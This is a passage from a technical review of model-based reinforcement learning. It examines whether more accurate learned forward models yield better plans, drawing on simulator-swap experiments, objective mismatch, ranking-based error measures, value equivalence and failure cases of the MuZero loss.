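A direct multi-step predictor, such as the one Asadi and colleagues proposed in 2019, never receives its own output, so it has no mismatch between training and rollout. But it takes a whole sequence of actions as input, which gets longer as the horizon grows, and the number of possible sequences grows much faster.

Lambert, Wilcox and colleagues, in *Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by describing the controller instead of its actions. Their trajectory-based model has the form

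$$\hat s_{t+h} = f(s_t, h, \theta_\pi)$$

where $h$ is the number of steps ahead and $\theta_\pi$ contains the controller's settings, such as how strongly it reacts to an error in a joint angle. Any two moments of a recorded trajectory make a training example, so a trajectory of $L$ steps yields about $L^2/2$ of them.

In simulation and on recorded quadrotor flights, this model was less accurate than one-step models for about the first 25 steps. Beyond about 50 steps, its squared error was five to ten times lower. It also predicted a controller's total reward more accurately. On the cart and pole, its squared error in predicted reward was 0.010, compared with 0.057 for a one-step model that received the true actions and 0.98 for one that computed them from its own predicted states.

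Lambert, Wilcox and colleagues also compared three planners for control on the same task, over 25 trials. Two planned only once, at the start, and of these the one using the trajectory-based model did better than the one using the one-step model. The third used the one-step model but replanned at every step, and it beat both. Replanning needs accuracy mainly over the next few steps, where the one-step model is stronger. The trajectory-based model also assumes that one controller with fixed settings acts throughout, so it cannot score the arbitrary action sequences that CEM proposes.

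Fast-LeWM, a 2026 variant of LeWM, accepts arbitrary action sequences. It predicts all future latent states in parallel from the current latent state and the planned actions. In Lin and Zhao's comparison, it beat LeWM on three tasks and scored lower on the other two, including Scene, a robot-arm task.

| Task | LeWM (recursive) | Fast-LeWM (direct) | CARE-WM (recursive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 83.7% | 91.3% | 96.3% |
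| PushT | 83.7% | 88.0% | 97.0% |
| OGBench-Cube | 67.3% | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| Reacher | 84.0% | 81.7% | 86.0% |
| Scene | 66.3% | 61.3% | 71.0% |

CARE-WM still feeds its predictions back into itself and has the highest score on every task except OGBench-Cube. At a horizon of five model steps, retraining the recursive model therefore improved scores more than removing the recursion did. This comparison does not test the theory for linear systems, which favours direct prediction when the input leaves out part of the state, because the models differ in how much history they receive as well as in how they were trained.

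## Experiments that replace the learned model with the exact simulator

Several of the training methods above lowered rollout error without raising success much. Researchers measure how much a planner could gain from better prediction by replacing the learned forward model with the exact simulator while keeping the task, planner and scoring function the same. Suppose a planner succeeds in 60% of episodes with the learned model and 90% with the simulator. Prediction error then accounts for 30 of the 40 percentage points by which the planner fell short of 100%. The other 10 have another cause, perhaps a search that never tried a good plan, a scoring function that ranked a bad plan above a good one, or a horizon that was too short.

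For each candidate plan, the program saves the simulator's state, runs the actions, records the outcome and restores the saved state. If the planner scores plans in latent space, the program can encode an image of the outcome and score it with the same function.

The subtraction does not always isolate the effect of prediction error, because exact predictions also change which plans CEM samples in its later rounds. Using a fixed pool of candidates avoids this. In an example from *pico-WAM* (2026), two models each choose a 12-step plan from the same pool of 256, and the simulator shows what both plans do. Neither plan moves the block, and the one with the lower cost in the simulator only brings the agent closer to it. Exact scoring cannot help much if a pool contains no good plan.

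### Planners that do far better with exact prediction

In *Modeling What Changes* (2026), a CEM planner had to push an object to within 5 cm of a goal in a scene with three objects. With the exact simulator, it solved every episode in about 11 steps. With either of two learned models, it solved none, while random actions solved 15%. One model predicted that objects would slide 5 to 10 cm without any contact. The other relied partly on velocity to detect when an object was about to move, and it predicted no motion from the nearly motionless states that the planner visited. After a change of inputs and retraining on more varied data, the planner solved 23% of episodes with the second model, which was not significantly better than random, and still solved none with the first.

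Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, found that replacing the learned model with the simulator made a large difference on one of five systems: a pole on a cart, a finger that spins an object, a ball on a string that has to land in a cup, a walker and a humanoid. The planner, a form of CEM, looked 19 to 125 steps ahead without a terminal value function, so it scored actions entirely by predicted rewards. On the first four systems, the learned models earned only slightly less reward than the simulator. Lutter and colleagues had tuned the planner's settings on the simulator, which if anything favours the simulator, so model error can have reduced the reward only slightly on those systems. On the humanoid, every learned model failed. The planner found actions that the model predicted would make the humanoid float in mid-air.

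The reward forecasts suggest that the planner exploited errors in the learned models. Its forecasts rarely exceeded the reward it received when it used the simulator, but they often did with the learned models, and at almost every step on the humanoid. The ball-in-cup model handled collisions correctly when it predicted the outcomes of recorded actions, but the planner still found actions for which the model predicted that the ball would pass through the bottom of the cup. Prediction error on recorded data was a poor guide to such failures. Lengthening the training rollouts kept lowering the mean squared error, but the reward was highest with rollouts of three to five steps.

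In *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces*, Holland, Talvitie and Bowling (2018) replaced the learned model with the exact simulator to study how far ahead an agent should plan. The agent used background planning to train a value function on six Atari games, taking 100 steps in the model for every real step. It could divide these into 100 rollouts of one step, one rollout of 100 steps, or something in between.

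When the model was a perfect copy of the game, one-step rollouts were the worst choice in every game. In all but one, they were little better than training the agent 100 times as often on the experience it already had. A single step from a remembered state seldom leads to an unfamiliar state. Longer rollouts did much better and approached the scores of an agent with 100 times as much real experience.

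With a learned model, rollouts of intermediate length usually worked best. In Asterix, for example, scores peaked at ten rollouts of ten steps. The exact model therefore helped most when rollouts were long, and would have given a one-step planner little benefit. Space Invaders and Seaquest were exceptions. In Space Invaders the learned model could not predict bullets, so no rollout length helped. In Seaquest the learned model sometimes did better than the exact one, and Holland and colleagues suggest that its training on expert play may have biased it in a useful direction.

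### MuZero with and without its guides

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) replaced the learned model in MuZero's tree search with the exact simulator. MuZero's policy and value networks normally guide this search. They removed the value network and estimated values by playing random moves in the model instead. In one version, which they call free search, they also gave every move the same prior probability.

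Free search worked with the exact simulator. With MuZero's learned model, it worked to some extent on Cart Pole but failed completely on Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. The test was severe because the search ran up to 16 steps ahead on Cart Pole, 128 on Lunar Lander and 32 on Breakout, while training had unrolled the model for only 10, 10 and 5 steps. The two complete failures occurred on the tasks where the search exceeded the training length by the largest factors.

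Restoring the policy network helped the learned model more than it helped the simulator, except on Breakout. To explain this, He et al. compared the model's predicted rewards with the real ones for every possible action sequence of four or eight steps. The errors were larger for sequences that MuZero was unlikely to play, because the training data came from its own play. The policy network therefore saves search effort and also keeps the search where the model is accurate. Even so, on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, planning with the learned model improved on the policy network's own play much less than planning with the simulator did, and on Breakout it did not improve on it at all.

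Replacing the learned model with the simulator changed little when both guides were in place. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ordinary MuZero agents and then gave them the simulator at test time. Across the environments, searching the simulator with 25, 125 or 625 simulations per move raised the score by a median of about 2 percentage points over the usual agent. With the learned model, 625 simulations lowered it by a median of 4.7 points, which may reflect compounding errors. The exception was Ms. Pac-Man, where the score more than doubled with the simulator. But the simulator also reveals when the ghosts will stop being edible, which the agent cannot see on the screen, so part of that gain may be unrelated to accuracy.

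Better predictions could add little at test time because the networks had already gained most of the benefit of search during training. Hamrick and colleagues scored the agents on a scale from 0 for an untrained policy to 100 for full MuZero. Agents that used tree search only during training reached a median of 90.3, and those that never looked more than one step ahead reached 46.7.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which expands every move without consulting the policy network. The agent then performed very poorly, even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a search with five simulations tries each of the five moves once and picks the one with the highest estimated value. This did far worse than following the policy network without any search. The only learned component left in the search was the value network, which is least accurate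 for moves the agent seldom makes, and breadth-first search tries those moves too.

### Exact prediction without a good candidate

Exact dynamics do not improve results on some tasks, such as Shah and Shrestha's pendulum and cart. In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) found the same on a harder task and looked for the cause. They replaced LeWM's predictor with the true dynamics but kept its encoder, its latent distance to the goal and its CEM settings. They also built a planner that keeps the learned predictor and adds an "intuition model", which learns from demonstrations which actions suit a given start and goal. It starts CEM from a retrieved demonstration and adds the intuition model's score to the usual one. They measured each success rate over 600 episodes.

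| Task | Learned predictor | Exact dynamics | Learned predictor with intuition model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 87.7% | 85.5% | 99.2% |
| OGBench-Cube | 66.2% | 76.8% | 94.7% |

On the cube task, exact dynamics removed about a third of the failures, while the intuition model removed more than four fifths. Gao and colleagues then examined the episodes that failed with exact dynamics. In 86 of 87 such failures in TwoRoom and 127 of 139 on the cube task, none of CEM's candidate plans reached the goal in either search. They conclude that the search, not the prediction, was the limit.

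However, when a population did contain successful plans, they made up 93–95% of it, which suggests that CEM had already converged. A converged population without any success can mean either that CEM never sampled a good plan or that the score led CEM away from good plans early on. In TwoRoom, the dot may have to move away from the goal to reach the door. Lin and Zhao's retrained LeWM, whose latent distances agreed better with walking distances, did better there. The swap could not have revealed this kind of problem because it kept the old encoder and its distances.

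Chang and colleagues give a case in which the search is clearly at fault. An agent stands at one end of a chain of states and receives a reward only at the other end. One of its $A$ actions moves it forward, and any other traps it forever in a state worth nothing. The planner has a perfect forward model and a perfect value function. It samples $m$ random sequences of $n$ actions and keeps the one with the highest value. Only one sequence in $A^n$ avoids the trap, so the chance of finding it is

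$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m$$

If only one action sequence earns a reward, 1,000 uniformly random samples with 10 actions per step include it with probability about 0.63 for a three-step sequence and $10^{-7}$ for a ten-step one. Improving the model can't raise these probabilities because the simulator is already exact. The cross-entropy method (CEM) would do no better at first, since every failing plan scores exactly zero, including those that came close.

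The example depends on uniform sampling. Chang and colleagues note that the agent could avoid the failure by acting on the value function, using a one-step search to try all ten actions and see which one keeps its value. With a policy that proposes the right action half the time, each ten-step sample would succeed with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about one in 1,000, and 1,000 samples would find the path 62% of the time. The calculation therefore counts against long, unguided searches but does not apply to TD-MPC2, which plans three steps ahead and takes some of its candidates from a policy.

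### Overestimation caused by search

For planners of that kind, Chang and colleagues offer a different explanation. They compared TD-MPC2 with MR.Q, a method that trains a similar forward model only to obtain good latent states and chooses actions with a policy network instead of searching. They added TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q, removed it from TD-MPC2, and trained every version from scratch. They gave both encoders the same kind of output layer so that the latent errors would be comparable.

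The table shows some of their 17 tasks. The dynamics error is in hundred-thousandths. The error in plan value is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual value of a three-step plan, including everything that follows it. The last two columns show how much search changed the final return.

| Task | Dynamics error, MR.Q | Dynamics error, TD-MPC2 | Error in plan value, MR.Q | Error in plan value, TD-MPC2 | Effect of search, MR.Q | Effect of search, TD-MPC2 |
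|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 3.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 3.4 | −174 | +40 |
| Dog, stand | 8.6 | 4.4 | 15.5 | 3.7 | −238 | −349 |
| Dog, run | 3.5 | 12.5 | 1.1 | 5.3 | −208 | +23 |
| Humanoid, stand | 5.3 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 41.2 | −757 | +234 |
| HalfCheetah (Gym) | 5.4 | 15.9 | 208 | 60 | −8,395 | +6,502 |
| Ant (Gym) | 4.8 | 11.5 | 137 | 539 | +166 | −1,901 |

MR.Q had lower dynamics error than TD-MPC2 on 13 of the 17 tasks and lower error in plan value on 11. Yet search worsened MR.Q's performance on 16 tasks and improved TD-MPC2's on 12. Model accuracy therefore did not determine whether search helped. However, both measures ignore the direction of the error, and only errors that overestimate a plan's value make search more likely to choose it.

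Chang and colleagues trace the harm to how the value function learns. Both methods train it towards the target

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

where $\pi$ is the policy network. When search chooses the agent's actions, the recorded data contain the search's actions, but the target asks what would happen if $\pi$ acted next. If $\pi$ prefers an action that the search never takes, no recorded outcome corrects the estimate. And because training pushes $\pi$ towards actions with high estimated values, it tends to prefer the overestimated ones. Their values then enter the targets for earlier states. Using search to compute the targets would remove the mismatch, but it would require a separate search for every one of the 256 samples in a training batch.

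At the end of training, Chang and colleagues compared the estimated values with the returns the agents obtained. Adding search to MR.Q caused overestimation on nearly every task. The overestimation was lowest on Ant, the only task where search had helped. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its estimates were much too high on the five tasks where it did better without search.

This is only a correlation, but the paper also tests an intervention. Its method, MRS.Q, adds search to MR.Q and trains ten value functions. It uses the lowest of the ten estimates both in the training target and at the end of each imagined rollout, so a plan scores well only if all ten estimates are high. In the table, Gym scores are relative to TD3, a standard model-free method, and the other scores are returns divided by 1,000.

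| Benchmark | MR.Q without search | MR.Q with search | MRS.Q | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 | 0.41 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| HumanoidBench, without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

MRS.Q differs from MR.Q in a few other settings, but the ensemble accounts for much of the gain. Going back to two value functions lowered MRS.Q's score by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands. The loss was only 0.04 on the DeepMind Control Suite, where MR.Q without search still did slightly better than MRS.Q. Making the same ensemble change in TD-MPC2 helped less, raising its score by at most 0.11.

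The experiments are good evidence that overestimation can spoil a search even when its model is fairly accurate. They are weaker evidence about how much accuracy matters, because Chang and colleagues didn't run either method with an exact simulator, which might have improved MRS.Q further.

### The plannable range

CEM planners that aim at a goal image usually have no value function, so their score doesn't account for anything after the last imagined step. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) measured how far away a goal can be before such a score stops being useful. They trained forward models on five frozen image and video encoders and tested them on Meta-World tasks.

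Their test starts from a moment $t$ in a successful demonstration. The model imagines the expert's next $H$ control steps and 100 random alternatives, and compares each rollout with the observation that the expert reached $L$ steps later. (One control step is two actions in the environment.) The score is the smallest distance along the rollout:

$$J_L(a) = \min_{1 \le k \le H} \left[\,1 - \cos(\hat z_{t+k}, z_{t+L})\,\right]$$

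The expert percentile is the percentage of random sequences that score better than the expert sequence. Zero is perfect and 50 is chance level. The plannable range is the largest tested $L$ at which the average percentile is at most 10.

With five-step rollouts, the range was five or ten steps for all five encoders. The expert needs 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks. Recordings of real WidowX robot arms gave ranges of zero to five recorded steps, but the results aren't directly comparable because the robots and control rates differ.

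Alrasheed and colleagues enlarged the forward model from 3.75 million parameters to 305.5 million. Its predictions improved, but the range stayed at ten steps. With the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, training the model on its own predictions for five steps instead of one extended the range from five steps to ten, but training on up to 20 steps did not extend it further. No length of training rollout helped with the VideoMAEv2 encoder.

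Longer rollouts at planning time did help. The table shows the expert percentile for the V-JEPA 2.1 model trained on five-step rollouts.

| Planning rollout | Target 5 steps ahead | Target 10 steps ahead | Target 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.5 | 5.2 | 32.9 |
| 10 steps | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| 20 steps | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A distant target makes the candidates hard to tell apart, because after five steps all of them are still far from it. On one task, the relative difference between the best and the average random candidate fell from 40% to 3% as the target moved from five to 20 steps ahead. Some good plans also must first move away from the target, for example to position the gripper before a grasp. On the drawer-closing task, about three quarters of the random sequences scored better than the expert's when the target was 20 steps away.

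Alrasheed and colleagues then put the exact simulator into a CEM planner with a five-step rollout. Across 16 tasks, the planner succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps ahead and in 41% when it was 20 steps ahead, compared with 76% and 40% for the learned model. The exact simulator's advantage was therefore about 16 percentage points at five steps but only about one point at 20. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the simulator's planner measured distances between the true positions of the hand and objects, while the learned model's planner measured distances in latent space.

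Alrasheed and colleagues compared predictor sizes only with five-step rollouts, because at longer ones every predictor ranked the expert ahead of all the random sequences. But with five-step rollouts and distant targets, planning fails even with perfect prediction, so a more accurate predictor had little chance to extend the range. The larger predictor's failure to do so is therefore not separate evidence that accuracy is unimportant.

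When the learned planner received only an image of the finished task, it succeeded in 30% of episodes with a five-step rollout and replanning. Without new observations, it succeeded in 23%. A 30-step rollout with replanning raised success to 47% with the same amount of computation and to 52% with six times as much. Replacing the final image with subgoals five steps ahead gave the 76% mentioned above. Those subgoals came from an expert's solution to the same episode, which a planner would not normally have. Hierarchical planners are designed to generate such subgoals themselves. In a related comparison, a planner with the same subgoals but an untrained predictor succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes, so the subgoals were not enough on their own.

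Alrasheed and colleagues also used the world model to choose among the proposals of a trained robot policy, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. The policy proposed eight action sequences, and the one predicted to come closest to the next subgoal was selected. Success over the 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%. On the seven tasks with room for improvement, the policy solved 30 of 140 episodes alone, 67 when the learned model was used to select actions, and 75 when the simulator was used instead. With eight sensible proposals and a nearby target, the learned model provided 82% of the benefit of exact prediction. On tasks with new objects or motions, where the policy alone solved 2.5% of episodes, choosing among its proposals raised success only to 6.2%.

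### Why the results differ

Exact prediction hardly helped with particular combinations of planner and score. Gao and colleagues used CEM with a latent distance and no terminal value, and Alrasheed and colleagues used CEM with a rollout that stopped well short of the target. Chang and colleagues assumed uniform random search in their chain. Hamrick and colleagues came closest to a planner with a learned policy and value function, but they used tree search and discretized continuous actions. These results show that exact prediction is not sufficient for good planning, but they don't show whether more accurate prediction would help once the search or the score is repaired.

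Alrasheed and colleagues have data on this for eight tasks with targets 20 steps ahead. They changed the rollout length for both the learned model and the simulator:

| Planning rollout | Candidates per round | Learned model | Exact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 100 | 16.9% | 3.8% |
| 20 steps | 25 | 29.4% | 46.3% |
| 20 steps | 100 | 36.9% | 55.0% |

With the short rollout, the simulator did worse than the learned model. The simulator's predictions are perfect, so this must be due to the different scores. With the longer rollout, the simulator was ahead by 17 or 18 points, and the learned model achieved only 29–39% of the simulator's gain. Some of that gap may also come from the scores, but one would expect such a gap if the short rollout had been hiding the effect of prediction error.

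A large gain from using the exact simulator also has more than one possible explanation. MuZero's unguided search did far better with exact dynamics, but a policy network also reduced the harm from model errors without making the model more accurate. Researchers can therefore reduce the same failure by improving the model or by keeping the search away from its errors.

Jia and colleagues found both kinds of limit with the same planner. For 64 PushT tasks, they took 900 of the candidate plans that CEM had considered with DINO-WM and executed them in the simulator. The planner's top candidate succeeded on 44 tasks, and choosing among the same candidates by their real outcomes would have raised this only to 47. On Meta-World, as described earlier, the planner's cost separated successes from failures well when it used real outcomes and hardly at all when it used predictions. The balance also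 shifted within PushT when they placed the goals twice as far away. In half of DINO-WM's failures on these harder tasks, the model rated a failing plan at least as highly as a known solution.

On the cube task, better search exposed errors in the model. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a planner on the world model's predictions. With LeWM as the world model, the planner succeeded on 92.7% of the easy goals and 83.4% of the hard ones. Many of the remaining failures came from false predictions about contact, in which the gripper missed the cube but the model predicted that the cube would stick to the arm. Better search can't correct these errors, but fine-tuning the model on episodes collected by the planner, and then retraining the planner, raised success on the hard goals to 88.6%. With PLDM in place of LeWM, the same procedure raised success on the hard goals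 from 66.6% to 84.8%.

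## Whether lower prediction error means better plans

Researchers usually have to choose between imperfect models, and they tend to keep the one with the lowest prediction error on held-out data. This makes sense only if models with lower error also produce better plans. Studies that measured both error and plan quality found that they often do, but not reliably, and some models with extremely low error could not be used for planning at all.

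### Objective mismatch

The problem is usually called objective mismatch, after *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020). A forward model is trained to give high probability to the recorded next states. The planner then uses the model to collect as much reward as possible, but the training loss doesn't include reward.

One study compared 1,000 models of a pole on a cart and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah. All the models came from PETS, which plans with CEM and an ensemble of probabilistic networks. The study recorded each model's average reward over ten trials and its log-likelihood on three test sets. Log-likelihood is higher when the model assigns more probability to the true next states. On expert trajectories, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. This trend weakened as the test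 data covered more of the state space, and there was no clear trend on data spread over the whole space. A model's accuracy in states that the task never visits is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will plan.

Prediction and reward also diverged during training. On the cart-pole task, the reward from probabilistic models peaked and later fell, while their validation loss was still slowly improving after 500 passes through the data. Choosing the model with the lowest validation loss would therefore have given worse plans than choosing an earlier one.

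Lambert and colleagues took a cart-and-pole model whose plans earned a reward of 176, compared with more than 179 for expert trajectories. They adjusted its last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters, to make the reward as low as possible without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. Along an expert trajectory, the planned actions changed little except around step 25, where the small change to the model greatly affected the control. The model still predicted well on average, but it was wrong where an important decision depended on it. Ordinary training doesn't search for such models, so the experiment shows that they exist but not how common they are.

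As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training examples near the expert trajectory. This helped when data were scarce. But models trained only on points very close to the trajectory did worse, because they failed when the controller strayed from it. The method also requires a solution to the task before training starts. Others have since proposed many more remedies, which Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) classify in their survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

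### The order of the candidates

A planner executes the candidate plan with the lowest predicted cost, so its choice depends on the order of the predicted costs, not their exact values. In this example, two models predict how far, in centimetres, each of three plans will miss a target.

| Plan | Actual miss | Predicted by model 1 | Predicted by model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
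| C | 3.0 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Average error | | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Model 1 is five times as accurate, but it leads the planner to choose B. Model 2 multiplies every miss by 1.5 and adds a centimetre, so its predictions are all far off but still in the right order, and the planner chooses A.

Lu and colleagues measure the harmful part of the error with what they call the decision-relevant residual (DRR). Multiplying all the predicted costs $\hat c_k$ by a positive number $a$ and adding a constant $b$ doesn't change their order. The DRR is the largest error that remains after choosing $a$ and $b$ to match the real costs $c_k$ as closely as possible:

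$$\mathrm{DRR} = \inf_{a>0,\;b}\; \max_k\, |a\hat c_k + b - c_k|$$

The real cost of the chosen plan exceeds the lowest real cost by at most twice the DRR, for the same reason as for value errors in the simulation lemma. Model 2 in the table has a DRR of zero. Model 1 has a DRR of 0.53, so its chosen plan can be at most 1.06 cm worse than the best plan, and it is 1 cm worse.

Lu and colleagues continued training LeWM and DINO-WM in three ways on several tasks, which gave 18 combinations of model, task and training method. They tested each model on fixed sets of 128 candidates whose real outcomes they knew from the simulator. Prediction error fell in all 18 cases, but the quality of the chosen plans improved by very different amounts. The table compares two cases with the same reduction in prediction error. Its last row gives the improvement as a share of what the planner would have gained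 by using the real outcomes. For measurements, they use an average version of the DRR in place of the largest error.

| | DINO-WM on PushT | LeWM on OGBench-Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in squared prediction error | 23% | 23% |
| Reduction in DRR | 19% | 3% |
| Change in pairs of plans ranked correctly | +7.8 points | −0.7 points |
| Share of possible improvement achieved | 57% | 8% |

The 8% on the cube task is within the noise. On a separate set of candidates for that task, the extra training changed 80% of the choices, but it improved only 13% and worsened 16%.

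Across all 18 cases, the reduction in squared error had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the improvement in choices, and the reduction in DRR had a rank correlation of 0.82. Lower prediction error is therefore a useful sign of better choices, but less reliable than lower DRR. The difference between the two correlations is uncertain because the cases come from only six model-task pairs.

Better choices from a fixed set of candidates do not always raise the success rate. DINO-WM's choices on PushT improved the most, but its success rate when replanning went from 91% to 90%. It still ended closer to the goal on average, and its success rate was already so high that it had little room to improve. Lu and colleagues cite World-in-World, a 2025 benchmark that tests visual world models in closed loop, among the studies in which accuracy and planning performance diverge. The two also diverged for Alrasheed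 and colleagues' 81-fold larger predictor with short rollouts. Lu and colleagues add that a closed-loop score does not show why, because each model leads the planner to different candidates and different states.

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* divides the error into a part shared by all candidates and a part that differs between them, then uses the simulator's outcomes to correct one part at a time and compare the benefits. In six of the 14 combinations of model and task where the shared part dominated, correcting only the differences gave a better ranking and a better top 30, although it left more total error. Correcting the shared part did not give clearly better choices in any of the 16 combinations tested. A separate test with LeWM on PushT and Reacher had the opposite result. That test used different candidates and executed the average of the selected plans, so the better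 correction may depend on the model or on how the planner uses it.

Squared error can also reward a model for understating the effect of actions. Let $g$ be the size of the predicted differences between candidates divided by the size of the real differences, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the two. The squared error of the differences, relative to their real size, is

$$1 + g^2 - 2gc$$

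If the model is mostly wrong about the direction ($c = 0.3$), differences of the right size ($g = 1$) give an error of 1.4, and shrinking them to $g = 0.3$ lowers the error to 0.91. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, further training with squared error on PushT reduced $g$ from 0.71 to 0.25 over 20 model steps without clearly improving the direction. Several alternative losses predicted the differences better on some tasks, but neither of the two tested with CEM clearly raised success compared with ordinary training for the same time.

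### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define value equivalence, MuZero's aim, in terms of the Bellman update. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to every state, the update is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s) = \mathbb E\,[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,]$$

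Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if they produce the same update for every policy and function in the set. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state A, worth 1, or state C, worth 0. A model that always predicts a third state, B, worth ½, produces the correct update even though it predicts the wrong state every time.

Whether a model is value-equivalent depends on the chosen sets of policies and functions. Adding to either set can only reduce the number of models that qualify, and if the sets include every policy and every function, only the true model qualifies. Grimm and colleagues also prove that when the available models are too simple to represent the environment exactly, training on the likelihood of next states can miss a value-equivalent model among them. This is the main argument for training a model on values when its capacity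 is limited.

Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, apply the idea to reaching goals from recorded data. They use a reward of −1 for every step before the goal. If a trajectory reaches the goal after $d$ steps, the return is

$$R(d) = -\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about −9.6 for a goal ten steps away and −63 for one a hundred steps away. Hu and Xu train the encoder, the forward model and a value function together so that the value at each predicted latent state matches this number. They don't require the predicted latent state to resemble the encoding of the real future observation.

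VPFlow succeeded in 63.2% of episodes on average over 17 OGBench datasets with directly readable states, compared with 32.9% for the best model-free method tested. On 13 datasets with images, the averages were 37.6% and 27.5%. Training the forward model to predict latent states instead of values reduced the latent error by a factor of between ten and a hundred million on the four datasets tested, but did not improve success on any of them. Success fell from 78.4% to 28.0% on one dataset and from 79.2% to 0% on another.

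This comparison is weak evidence against predicting states, because the state-predicting version had no protection against representation collapse. Hu and Xu attribute its failure to collapse. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* reports the same problem in LeWM, where removing the penalty against collapse lowered prediction error by four orders of magnitude and reduced success on every task.

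Hu and Xu provide better evidence from successful episodes on one image dataset, where they divided the latent error by the size of the latent state. VPFlow's relative latent error was still larger than the state-predicting version's, but its value error was usually smaller. A planner can therefore succeed despite a large latent error if the values are accurate enough.

Much of VPFlow's success also depends on where it searches. A trained policy turns random noise into sequences of actions, and VPFlow searches over the noise, so its candidates stay close to recorded behaviour. Averaged over all 30 datasets, the policy alone succeeded in 28.0% of episodes and the full planner in 52.1%. Searching the actions directly with CEM, using the same model and score, lowered success to 10.0%. Hu and Xu attribute this to the search exploiting errors on unfamiliar actions, so training on values does not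 remove that danger.

### A wrong model that scores better than the true one

MuZero's training loss compares the recorded rewards with those the model predicts when rolled out from a real state under the recorded actions. Jiang proves with a two-step example that, in a stochastic environment, this loss can be lower for a wrong model than for the true one, even with unlimited data.

The first action has no effect, and the environment moves to state A or state C with equal probability. In A, going left earns 1 and going right earns 0. In C, the rewards are reversed. A third state, B, would give ½ for either action, but the environment never enters it. The agent that collects the data chooses its actions at random. The true model predicts A or C with equal probability, and the wrong model always predicts B. Both models include the correct rewards for all three states.

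Suppose the recorded second action is "left". The true model samples its own state independently of the recording, so its prediction is often for the other state. The table gives the squared error in each case.

| Recorded state and reward | True model draws A, predicts 1 | True model draws C, predicts 0 | Wrong model predicts ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reward 1 | 0 | 1 | ¼ |
| C, reward 0 | 1 | 0 | ¼ |

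All four combinations of recorded and drawn state are equally likely, so the true model's average loss is ½, while the wrong model's is ¼. The losses are the same for going right. But the best policy goes left in A and right in C, which always earns 1, and the wrong model gives this policy a value of only ½. If the agent could also leave at the first step with a reward of 0.7, a planner using the wrong model would do so and earn 0.3 less than the best policy.

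*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of failure to the variance of the model's own predictions. The loss adds that variance to the error in the average prediction, so it penalises a model for being random even when the environment is random too. In Jiang's example, the randomness of the recorded rewards adds ¼ to the loss of both models, and the randomness of the true model's own predictions adds another ¼ to its loss, giving ½ for the true model and ¼ for the wrong one.

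Their correction uses at least two samples from the model to estimate the variance, then subtracts it. In Jiang's example this leaves both models with a loss of ¼. The wrong model no longer has the lower loss, but the loss still cannot identify the true model, because both predict the right average reward for every fixed sequence of actions. The models are value equivalent for a policy that acts at random, but not for one that chooses actions based on the state.

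MuZero uses the same loss to train its value function. With a stochastic model, this loss makes the value estimates of different states that can follow from the same starting point more alike, even if one state is much better than another. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the value function with a separate, standard loss. They also prove that a deterministic model can be enough to get one-step values right in a stochastic environment, although corrected stochastic models performed better in some of their tests.

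Another of Jiang's examples shows that the loss can also fail in a deterministic environment. An episode earns 1 if its last action is left and 0 if it is right. A wrong model predicts these rewards correctly except for one sequence, going right at every step, for which it predicts 100. Random play produces that sequence of $H$ actions with probability $2^{-H}$, or about once in a million episodes for 20 steps. Until the sequence appears in the data, the wrong model has the same loss as a correct one, but a thorough search using the wrong model would choose that sequence. Training on next states would need far less data to rule the wrong model out. Jiang built these examples to find the limits of the loss and notes that the loss may be sound in more structured settings, such as linear systems with Gaussian noise.

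### When latent distance does not measure steps to the goal

For planners that score plans by latent distance, better predictions help only if that distance ranks outcomes correctly. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* tested this by scoring the same 300 candidates twice, first from LeWM's predictions and then from the real outcomes. Using the real outcomes raised the rank correlation between score and physical error from 0.46 to 0.98 on Reacher and from 0.19 to 0.63 on PushT. On the cube task, the correlation was close to zero both times, so better predictions could not have improved the ranking.

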